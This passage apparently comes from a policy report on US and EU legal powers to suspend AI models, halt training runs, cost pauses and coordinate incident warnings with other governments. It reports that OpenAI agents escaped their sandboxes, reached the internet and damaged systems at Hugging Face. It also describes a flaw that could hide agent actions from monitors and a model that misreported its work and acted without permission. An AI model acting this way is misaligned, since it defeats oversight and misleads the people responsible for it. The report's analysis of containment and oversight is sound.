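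The California ruling is more useful as a guide to procedure. Lin accepted that officials may sometimes act before hearing from a company, for example when a suspected terrorist group could move its money out of reach. But they need evidence of urgency, and she found none. The Washington court was more willing to defer to the Pentagon, but officials cannot know which court will hear the next case. If they can wait even a few hours during an attack, they should tell the developer what they intend to do, show it the unclassified evidence and record its answer.

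### Emergency powers, consumer law and injunctions

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the President can declare a national emergency and block transactions in which a foreign person has an interest. The Treasury could use it to freeze the money of a foreign group that rents a model to carry out attacks. Sanctions against Russia already cover some cloud services. But the threat has to come wholly or substantially from abroad, so the act is poorly suited to an accident at an American developer. According to Harvard Law Review, it is a weaker basis than export law even for restricting foreign users of Fable, because IEEPA exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

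The President has another emergency power under section 706 of the Communications Act. After proclaiming a war or threat of war, he can close facilities for wire communication or put them under government control. A broad reading might include a data centre's network connections. The developer would reply that it runs a computing service and that a software accident is not a threat of war. The loss of essential services may be as serious an objection to closing a whole data centre as these legal arguments.

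Consumer protection law offers a slower way to restrict a model. The FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers, or whose practices cause them substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. In a 2021 settlement, it required the photo company Everalbum to delete algorithms built from users' pictures, and in a 2023 settlement it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. In an AI incident, the FTC would have a good case if the developer had lied about its safeguards, but a harder one if the developer had described them honestly and they had failed.

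In urgent cases, a federal court can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without first hearing the other side. The order normally expires after 14 days unless the court extends it. The Justice Department obtained one in 2011 against Coreflood, a network of infected computers that criminals used for fraud. The court let the government take over the criminals' servers and send the infected computers a command to stop running the malware.

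An order against a developer would be harder to obtain. The law used against Coreflood concerns fraud, and an agent that damages computers without anyone's instructions may not have defrauded anybody. Victims of computer crime can also sue for an injunction, but they usually have to show that the defendant intended the unauthorised access. A developer that did not know what its agents were doing could deny that intent, though its denial would be weaker if it had seen the victims' logs and kept the agents running. State law on negligence or public nuisance might help because it does not always require intent. A hospital or a state attorney general could therefore have a clearer legal basis for suing than the federal government.

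### No clear power to stop a training run

No federal statute clearly lets an official order an American developer to stop a training run inside the United States. The June 2026 executive order relies on voluntary cooperation. An "is informed" letter can restrict who gets access to a model, including foreign employees. That could slow a run with engineers from many countries, but the developer could continue with its American staff.

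The Defense Production Act comes closest to letting the President stop a training run. The President can make companies give priority to defence contracts, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. Officials might try to assign a developer's data centre to other work, leaving no processors for the training run. The developer would object that Congress passed the act to get things produced, not to stop production. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic importance.

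The act is better suited to obtaining help. Officials could use a priority order to reserve computing power for hospitals or to buy a developer's services for finding and repairing flaws. Under Commerce's rules, a company may have as little as six hours to accept or reject such an order after a disaster. A company can turn down an order for something it does not normally supply. That rule would have given Anthropic a strong argument if Hegseth had demanded a version of Claude without its restrictions. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it, so officials would first have to check that the part they wanted was still in force.

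### Taking control of a company

The main limit on seizing a company comes from the 1952 Supreme Court case *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The mills' owners sued, and within two months the Court ruled six to three that neither a statute nor the President's constitutional powers allowed the seizure, even though the armed forces needed steel.

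Courts usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Under that test, the President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, weakest when Congress opposes it, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. Truman's power was at its weakest because Congress had considered and rejected a proposal in 1947 to allow the seizure of factories in labour disputes. Congress has mostly been silent about seizing AI developers, so a president's power to seize one would be uncertain, and it would be weaker if Congress had recently voted down such a power.

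Congress has left at least one narrow seizure power in force. Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, the President can place orders for goods that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, and can take over a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. The law is meant to obtain goods, so it would be an odd basis for shutting down a model, though a lawyer could try to argue that it applies.

A new statute could give the government much broader powers, although the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay fair compensation for any property it took. Congress can move quickly in a crisis. In July 2008 it gave a regulator new powers over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the regulator took control of both that September. A company can also agree to give the government influence, as Intel did in August 2025 when it granted the United States a stake of about 10%. A developer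 facing lawsuits after a disaster might accept such a deal, but talks would take far longer than an attack. Officials would not need to decide whether nationalisation is good policy before stopping a running model.

### The EU's explicit power over models

The European Union has a law written for this purpose, the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and test the model, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses faces the same fines as one that fails to report an incident.

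The Commission does not appear to have used its power to restrict a model by mid-November 2026, although OpenAI had notified it of the Hugging Face breach. Slow procedure may be a weakness of this power. The Commission can begin with a "structured dialogue" and accept binding promises instead of imposing a measure. Before it imposes one, the developer normally has at least ten working days to respond, though officials can shorten that period in an emergency.

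The power also covers only the EU market. A developer could withdraw a model from European customers but keep running it in America, and its agents could still attack a hospital in Lyon. A model used only in the developer's own laboratory, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, might never have been on the EU market. The Commission still has a clearer legal basis than Commerce had in June, and developers know beforehand what it can ask of them.

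### A running model and a disputed cause

Suppose AI agents are breaking into the control systems of water companies in three states. Logs from two of the companies point to a hosted frontier model. The developer says that someone has disguised the traffic, and refuses to suspend the model because hospitals and banks depend on it. Officials think there is a 60% chance that the model is responsible.

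Officials should first ask the developer to suspend the matching accounts and pause agents that do cybersecurity work, the same narrow steps as in the hospital and payment attack. They should send the victims' logs with the request, so that the developer can check them and can no longer claim ignorance. At the same time, the FBI should seek a warrant for the developer's records. If those records contain the commands that the water companies logged, the dispute may be resolved by the afternoon.

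If the developer still refuses, the water companies and their states can ask a judge for a temporary order limited to the same accounts and functions. A 60% chance could be enough in principle, because civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not. But the judge would want to know where the figure came from and whether the developer had broken a law. The Justice Department could support the request with evidence from the FBI and CISA.

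The fallback is an "is informed" letter, which could work within hours. The June letter did, but only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans. A developer that has since learned to check nationality could obey the letter and keep serving an American whose agents were attacking the water companies. The letter would also do little if the agents were running in the developer's own tests, as OpenAI's were in July. Commerce should therefore combine the letter with the court request, and state what evidence would persuade the department to lift the controls. Rozenshtein's main complaint about the June letter was that it had no such standard.

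A short suspension would also produce evidence about the cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that the model is responsible. If it is, there is an 80% chance that the attacks would stop within six hours of the suspension, and if it isn't, there is a 10% chance that they would stop anyway. If the attacks stop, the probability that the model was responsible rises to about 92% (0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1)). If they continue, it falls to 25%, and officials should be ready to restore the service. An attacker who heard about the suspension could stop on purpose to shift the blame to the model, so the FBI should keep checking the logs whether or not the attacks stop.

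## Deciding whether frontier training runs stop or continue

Suspending a model that may be doing harm does not stop its developer from training a successor. That training has probably already begun, perhaps from the same base model and with the same fault. No federal statute clearly lets an official halt it, so the developer would probably decide whether to continue, under whatever pressure the government could apply.

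### The money at stake

After Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft reported first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put their combined capital spending plans for 2026 at about $725 billion, up 77% on the year before. Much of this is for data centres and their processors. Developers that rent computing power have also made long-term commitments. In November 2025, Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The company expected to end that year with annualised revenue of just over $20 billion.

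A developer needs customers to keep buying better models to pay such bills, and those customers may switch to a rival if the developer's next model is late. Anthropic warned investors in its October prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches. The share sale that followed in November raised $81 billion, the most on record (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

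A long halt could also hurt people who have never used these products, because their pensions hold shares in AI companies. By the end of November, a sell-off in AI stocks had already pushed the S&P 500 into a correction, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted. Governments have a strategic interest too, because the models that companies sell also help intelligence agencies and armed forces find flaws in software, and officials do not want a foreign state to have the best models.

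### Arguments for continuing

Opponents of a halt usually argue first that it would help foreign rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a full stop in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead is six months, an 11-day pause uses up about 6% of it and a six-week pause about 23%. The argument is therefore weak against one short pause but much stronger against a long pause or a short one that officials keep extending. A lead also matters little if a foreign state can steal the model weights, so a developer that spends the pause improving security may protect more of its lead than it loses.

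OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, so a halt to training could leave hospitals and banks with older tools while attackers improve theirs. But defenders could keep using existing models during a halt. The outages of November 2026 also suggest that defenders lack time to test patches, and a stronger model that finds more flaws would not give them more time.

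Leaving processors idle is expensive, and developers will point out that they have already paid for them. That money is spent whether or not training continues, so officials should count only what is lost during the idle time. A developer with large debts is an exception, because it might run out of cash during a halt of several months. Officials could help it postpone payments.

### Arguments for stopping

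Developers often build several models on one base, so a fault can pass from one model to the next. A successor can also be worse than the model it replaces. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The best argument against stopping every run is that many faults are in the systems around a model rather than in the model itself. If an agent escaped because someone left a network port open, engineers can close the port while training continues.

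For the first few days, nobody may know what kind of fault caused the harm. The Hugging Face breach, which followed OpenAI's restart of its tests on 7 July, is a good reason to stop training while the cause is unknown. The halt needs a time limit, though, because some causes never become clear. It also needs an exception for experiments, because investigators may have to retrain small versions of a model with one ingredient removed to see whether the bad behaviour disappears.

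A stronger successor may be better at escaping its test environment or hiding what it does, and it can cause harm during training, before anyone decides to release it. Pausing training reduces this risk only to the extent that somebody uses the time to find and fix problems. If the developer just waits, skeptics are right that a pause only postpones the danger.

### What a halt could cover

| Scope | What it prevents | What it costs | How to check compliance |
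|---|---|---|---|
| One model | New versions of a model with a known fault | Delay to one product; staff and processors can move to others | Evaluators inspect stored weights and the list of running jobs |
| One type of training | Harm from a risky method, such as training agents with live tools | Slower progress on the skills that method teaches | Job records and network logs |
| One developer | Faults in its shared software, security or working habits | Its whole research programme, and some customers | Staff interviews, processor records and evaluators on site |
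| All runs above a computing threshold | A fault common to several developers; rivals exploiting one company's pause | Delay across the industry; foreign developers catch up | Cloud providers' records, chip inventories and inspections |

Officials should define the halt by the dangerous activity, which may not be training. In July, OpenAI's agents did their damage during tests, which an order covering only training would not have stopped. OpenAI itself began with a broader halt. It stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could run code or reach the internet through a tool (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It then reviewed the jobs one by one and let the safe ones resume.

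A rule for stopping large training runs would need a numerical threshold, such as the 10^26 calculations that President Biden's 2023 order used for its reporting rule. A cluster of 100,000 processors, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations per second, would need about 29 days to reach that total, so officials would probably have time to notice a new run of that size. They could miss a shorter run that improves an existing model, unless the rule also counts the calculations used to train the original.

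A halt of any scope is hard to verify because data centres use electricity whether they are training a model or serving customers. A power meter can show that a building is idle, but not that it has switched from training to other work. Tech Trenches similarly objects that Anthropic's delay cannot be checked, because nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. It still accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

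Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access, could check the list of running jobs directly. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such evaluators. Thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says their access has fallen short of an employee's in practice, partly because developers have trade secrets to protect. To verify a halt, evaluators would need much less than full access, because the job list, the processors assigned to each job and the network logs would show most violations.

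Officials can sensibly start with the narrowest halt that covers the suspected fault. If investigators cannot rule out a wider fault within a few days, officials can ask the developer to extend the halt to related runs. Officials would need evidence that several developers share the problem, such as a flaw in software those developers all use, before asking the whole industry to stop.

### The pauses of 2026

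OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL) twice in 2026. RL is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the attempts that work. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the earlier and usually longer stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data.

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Hugging Face breach; signs that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability | RL training of the latest models meant for release; the largest planned RL run | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Largest run on 28 August |
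| OpenAI, September | A research model got limited internet access through a configuration error | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | 1 October |
| OpenAI, 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in safety tests | Release of that model | No planned release | Same base to be trained further |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident; a higher standard for security and behaviour | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Planned for January |

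OpenAI's August pause was partial. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and OpenAI used them to check its safeguards before restarting the largest run. *Path to Astra*, a later OpenAI post, gives the date of that restart.

OpenAI ended its September pause in frontier training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the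 live internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web uses. OpenAI fixed the problems it found, and said it had seen no route to the internet that an agent could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the company's monitors.

This is good evidence that an 11-day pause can achieve something, since the flaws were real and at least one affected other companies. It is weaker evidence that the restart was safe, because OpenAI itself found the problems, fixed them and decided that it had done enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

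The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate decision. The model was less honest and went beyond its instructions, continuing tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI gave up a product but could continue training on the same base model.

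Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied by January. It is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights. Scripps News reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks a very substantial delay in such a close race. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, in its prospectus, so the announcement was less new than the headlines suggested.

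Neither company seems to have published what its pause cost in dollars. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos from February to June probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. Investors did not seem alarmed by the later delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

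### Proposals to slow the whole field

Amodei wants the government to be able to block training or release when a model passes a capability threshold and its safeguards have not kept up. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly better model to improve the next one, so that AI systems don't build their successors faster than people can understand them. Anthropic has started with an experimental 14-day wait that exempts safety and security work. Because much research serves both safety and capabilities, an outside evaluator would have to check which work the company exempts.

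Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, compares these measures using a model of AI progress built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project. In the model, Anthropic's pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. He thinks this slightly understates the effect. A 14-day waiting period, if developers kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day period by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a halt covering one large run may delay a developer by much less time than the halt lasts.

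Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time for an agreement with China. He doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing how to make a superhuman system safe. Amodei thinks careful work can make the risks very small. Their disagreement affects when training should restart after an emergency stop. If Amodei is right, it should restart once the developer has fixed the fault, but if Lifland is right, most of the danger would remain after that fix.

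OpenAI takes a position between them. It says nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, and it wants international standards so that careful developers do not lose out to careless ones (Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*).

### Safety cases as a condition for restarting

A developer could decide on its own to restart training, as OpenAI did in October, or it could first persuade someone else that restarting is safe. A safety case is one way to do this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier RL run starts or continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because OpenAI does not yet expect to match the rigour of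 aviation or nuclear power.

A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. The training team writes a case explaining how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently and presents both in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review both documents, and any one of them can veto the run.

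Under the proposal, the run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, the developer follows a prepared plan to pause every related run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and the developer publishes what it learned from any serious incident.

By 18 November, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and mandatory reviews before each new stage. It also said it believed frontier training should have no live internet access. These commitments are useful, but the leaders who can veto a run all work for the company that pays for the processors left idle during a pause, and OpenAI does not offer the government a veto.

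Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore rely on loose judgement while under heavy pressure to approve, and developers would continue as before with the reviewers' approval. He also thinks that stopping only when a case fails may be too late, because the ability to stop should be tested before it is urgently needed.

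His objection is convincing for broad claims, such as that a new model will never deceive its users. It is weaker after an incident, when the developer has a particular failure to explain. A claim that agents cannot reach the internet from a certain cluster is narrow enough that outsiders could spend a week trying to disprove it.

The developer could be required to identify the cause of the harm, or show which runs could not share it, before restarting training that was halted at the government's request. METR, CAISI or another outside body would test the fix before the restart. Training would resume with smaller runs, under the technical checks that NIST and the other agencies recommend. If nobody finds the cause, officials could still allow a restart with tighter limits on tool and network access. The halt should end on a fixed date unless officials give reasons to renew it, because a developer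 that cannot prove its runs are unaffected might otherwise wait indefinitely.

### What two idle weeks cost

Suppose officials halt a training run for 14 days, leaving idle a $40 billion cluster that the developer is writing off evenly over five years. The cluster costs about $22 million a day whether or not anyone uses it, so the halt costs about $307 million. If the harm that officials fear would cost $100 billion, the halt pays for itself when it cuts the chance of that harm by more than about 0.31 percentage points.

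Published figures can replace the invented ones. OpenAI and its partners planned to spend $500 billion on ten gigawatts of data centres in their Stargate project, or $50 billion per gigawatt. In 2025 Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers to five years. Spread over five years, a one-gigawatt cluster costs about $27 million a day. As for the harm, the White House estimated that NotPetya, Russian malware that spread around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage. At the high end, the insurance market Lloyd's in 2023 described a hypothetical attack on a payments system that would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years.

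| Idle time | Cost of a one-gigawatt cluster | Reduction needed for a $10 billion harm | Reduction needed for a $3.5 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days, as in OpenAI's September pause | $301 million | 3.0 percentage points | 0.009 percentage points |
| 14 days, as in its August pause | $384 million | 3.8 percentage points | 0.011 percentage points |
| 42 days, as in Anthropic's delay | $1.15 billion | 11.5 percentage points | 0.033 percentage points |

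The costs in the table are too high in one respect, because a developer can usually use part of a paused cluster to serve customers or test safeguards. If it used 70% of the cluster for other work of equal value, the 11-day pause would cost about $90 million, and reducing the probability of even the smaller harm by 0.9 percentage points would justify it. How much of the cluster a developer can reuse depends on the fault. For example, it cannot easily serve customers from a cluster that engineers have disconnected from the internet.

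Competitive delay adds to the loss. If the pause makes a new model 11 days late, and the model would have earned $20 million a day in extra profit, the developer loses another $220 million, which brings the total back to about $310 million. A government should not count all of this loss, however, because if customers buy from another American developer in the meantime, the profit goes to that company instead. The public loses only the benefits that nobody else can supply, and possibly some of the national lead.

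The full condition is that a halt is worthwhile if

*Δp* × *H* > (1 − *r*) × *C* + *D*,

where *Δp* is the reduction in the chance of the harm, *H* the cost of the harm, *r* the share of the cluster that finds other work, *C* the cost of leaving it all idle and *D* the cost of delay.

*Δp* is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that the next model causes the harm, and a 20% chance that the fault responsible would be found and fixed during a pause. The pause then cuts the risk by one percentage point. For a harm the size of NotPetya, that reduction justifies an 11-day pause only if most of the cluster can be used for other work and the delay costs little. For the Lloyd's scenario, the expected benefit is many times the cost of even six idle weeks. Officials who estimate similar probabilities may therefore disagree about a pause because they have very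 different disasters in mind.

### Halts in other industries

The US government has stopped risky activities before, usually with clearer legal powers than it has over AI training. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In late May, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells. A federal judge blocked the order in June because the department had not justified such a broad halt. The department issued a second order in July that described the equipment it was worried about, and lifted that order in October.

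Drilling did not return to normal in October. The department approved the first comparable new well only at the end of February 2011, after companies had shown that they could contain a blowout in deep water. An AI halt could also continue past its official end, since a developer with permission to restart may still have to pass new tests. The Gulf case supports making containment a condition for restarting. It also shows that early estimates can overstate the economic harm of a halt. The department first expected up to 23,000 job losses, but a government report that September put the temporary losses at 8,000 to 12,000, partly because companies had kept many workers on.

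The analogy has limits because inspectors can see a drilling rig from a boat, each well already needed a federal permit, and no foreign oil company gained a lasting advantage from a few months of American delay.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is closer to halting one AI model. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down. Every 737 MAX had the same software, just as every copy of a model has the same weights. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after many other countries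 had done so.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Before flights resumed, Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, and pilots had to train in a simulator. This is a good precedent for stopping every copy of an AI model while leaving the company's other products alone. But crash investigators could read the flight recorders and reproduce the fault. Investigators may never trace an AI model's behaviour to one cause that clearly, so a rule that kept a model shut down until they had a full explanation could amount to a permanent ban.

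A halt to training stronger successors to a harmful AI model would resemble the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more dangerous to study it. After a series of accidents at federal laboratories, none of which caused an outbreak, the White House stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers with existing projects to stop voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health later exempted some projects, which suggests that the original definition covered work officials did not want to stop. Funding resumed in December 2017, more than three years later, once the government had a new process for reviewing proposals.

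Officials managed that pause by controlling the funding, which they cannot do with training runs that private investors pay for. The pause's three-year length is also a concern, because that would span several generations of frontier models. The government spent that time writing a review process it could have prepared earlier.

### Arrangements to make beforehand

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies some developers already have for halting development or release if safeguards are not good enough for the risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August, OpenAI judged that Astra might have reached this threshold, so it began monitoring all use of the model with tools. But the developer sets the threshold, decides whether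 a model has reached it and can rewrite the policy.

A pause clause in an agreement with the government would be harder to change. Officials could offer something the developer wants, such as a federal contract or help with security, in exchange for the clause. If an agent reached the internet from a closed environment, the clause might require the developer to stop similar runs for 14 days, give evaluators the job list and logs, and wait for an outside test before restarting. It should also specify who can extend the pause and on what evidence. The government and the developer would then not have to negotiate these terms while an agent was still uncontained.

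Competitors who agree among themselves to pause training could face antitrust claims. The Defense Production Act offers some protection for voluntary agreements that the government has approved, and officials could set up such an agreement in advance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and it could write common terms for a pause. Developers could ask cloud companies and lenders for a contract clause that postpones payments during a pause under those terms, so that a company short of cash has less reason to resist one.

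The government could also reserve some of the idle processors for defence. During a halt, they could run an older model that officials trust, which would look for flaws in hospital software or test patches before installation. The parties would have to agree beforehand on the model, the price and who may use it. They would also need a network that the faulty model cannot reach, or the reserve would be useless in an emergency.

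Insurance could cover part of the cost of a pause. A policy that paid 80% of idle costs after the first three days would pay about $241 million for a 14-day halt of the one-gigawatt cluster. The developer would then have less reason to hide an incident that might lead to a pause, but also less reason to prevent one, so the insurer should refuse to pay if the developer concealed earlier near-misses. Insurers may not want to sell such policies, because a fault common to several developers could lead them all to claim in the same week.

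Nuclear power offers a model for spreading such losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant buys private insurance, now about $500 million per site, and all reactor operators contribute if an accident costs more. Together these layers provide about $16 billion, and the act limits the operators' liability to that amount. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. A cap on liability would weaken that incentive, since developers would not pay for losses above the cap.

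Amodei opposes weakening existing liability law, and says a company should remain responsible for harm it carelessly causes even if it has complied with every regulation. Thezvi agrees, but adds that liability is not enough on its own. One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it has. A $100 billion harm would exceed the $81 billion Anthropic raised from its share sale. The Lloyd's scenario would cost more than twice the company's market value of about $1.3 trillion, much of which would disappear as soon as investors learned who was responsible.

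## Informing and coordinating with other governments

If an AI agent developed in the United States damages systems abroad, the government there may be unable to stop it because the developer, its logs, and usually the processors running the agent are in the United States. U.S. officials would therefore have to warn affected countries, share the evidence those countries need to protect themselves, and convince any rival that an accident was not an attack.

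### What goes wrong when each task is late

If a warning comes late, the damage has more time to spread, and the victim may already have deleted its own logs, as could easily have happened in the Medicare case.

Technical evidence also loses value quickly. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new coronavirus by the first days of January 2020, but nobody published the genome until 11 January. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. In a cyber incident, the equivalent of the genome is a list of the addresses, stolen passwords and software flaws that an AI agent used. Without that list, each country has to identify them itself while the agent moves on to new victims.

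After an AI accident, governments may have only hours to reassure each other that they are not under attack. A government that thinks a rival is switching off its power grid may retaliate or put its forces on alert, and the rival may mistake the alert for preparation for war. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews. A message about an AI accident must likewise reach the people who would decide whether to retaliate.

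### Channels for allies and for disease

Close allies already exchange warnings about cyberattacks. CISA and the NSA regularly publish joint advisories with the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. These agencies are used to handling network addresses and malware samples but have less experience with an AI agent's transcript, which may run to thousands of pages and contain a developer's trade secrets.

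The officials best able to interpret a model's transcript work in national AI safety and security institutes. Nine countries and the European Commission launched a network of these institutes in November 2024, and its members have tested models together. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members know whom to contact, but the network has no mandate to manage an emergency, and China is not a member.

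Governments' clearest duties to inform others concern disease. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess a worrying event and another 24 hours to notify the WHO if the event may be an international emergency. For an unfamiliar disease, it must notify the WHO if at least two of these criteria are met: the event is serious, it is unusual, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade. None of the criteria concerns the cause, so a government can notify the WHO before anyone knows whether an AI model was involved. An agreement on AI incidents could usefully copy that feature. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so it may no longer be bound by these deadlines, and its officials might have to call other governments one at a time.

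### The US-China incident channel

American and Chinese officials first discussed an emergency line for AI at a 2023 summit in Woodside, California, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and shifted the discussion to export controls. That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in spring 2026.

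In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first AI dialogue in US-China trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later the two countries' presidents announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' nearly identical texts. Each promises "a bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing expected it "in November 2026". Neither text defines an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and that nobody had specified what information each side would share.

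On 10 November Bessent described plans to exchange methods for testing models before release, discuss how to preserve human control, and create a direct line for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the line was working. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed the 27th for the next dialogue.

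It is doubtful that this meeting took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. The summit could generously be counted as the promised exchange. In December, however, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Neither government seems to have published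 an account of a meeting on the 27th.

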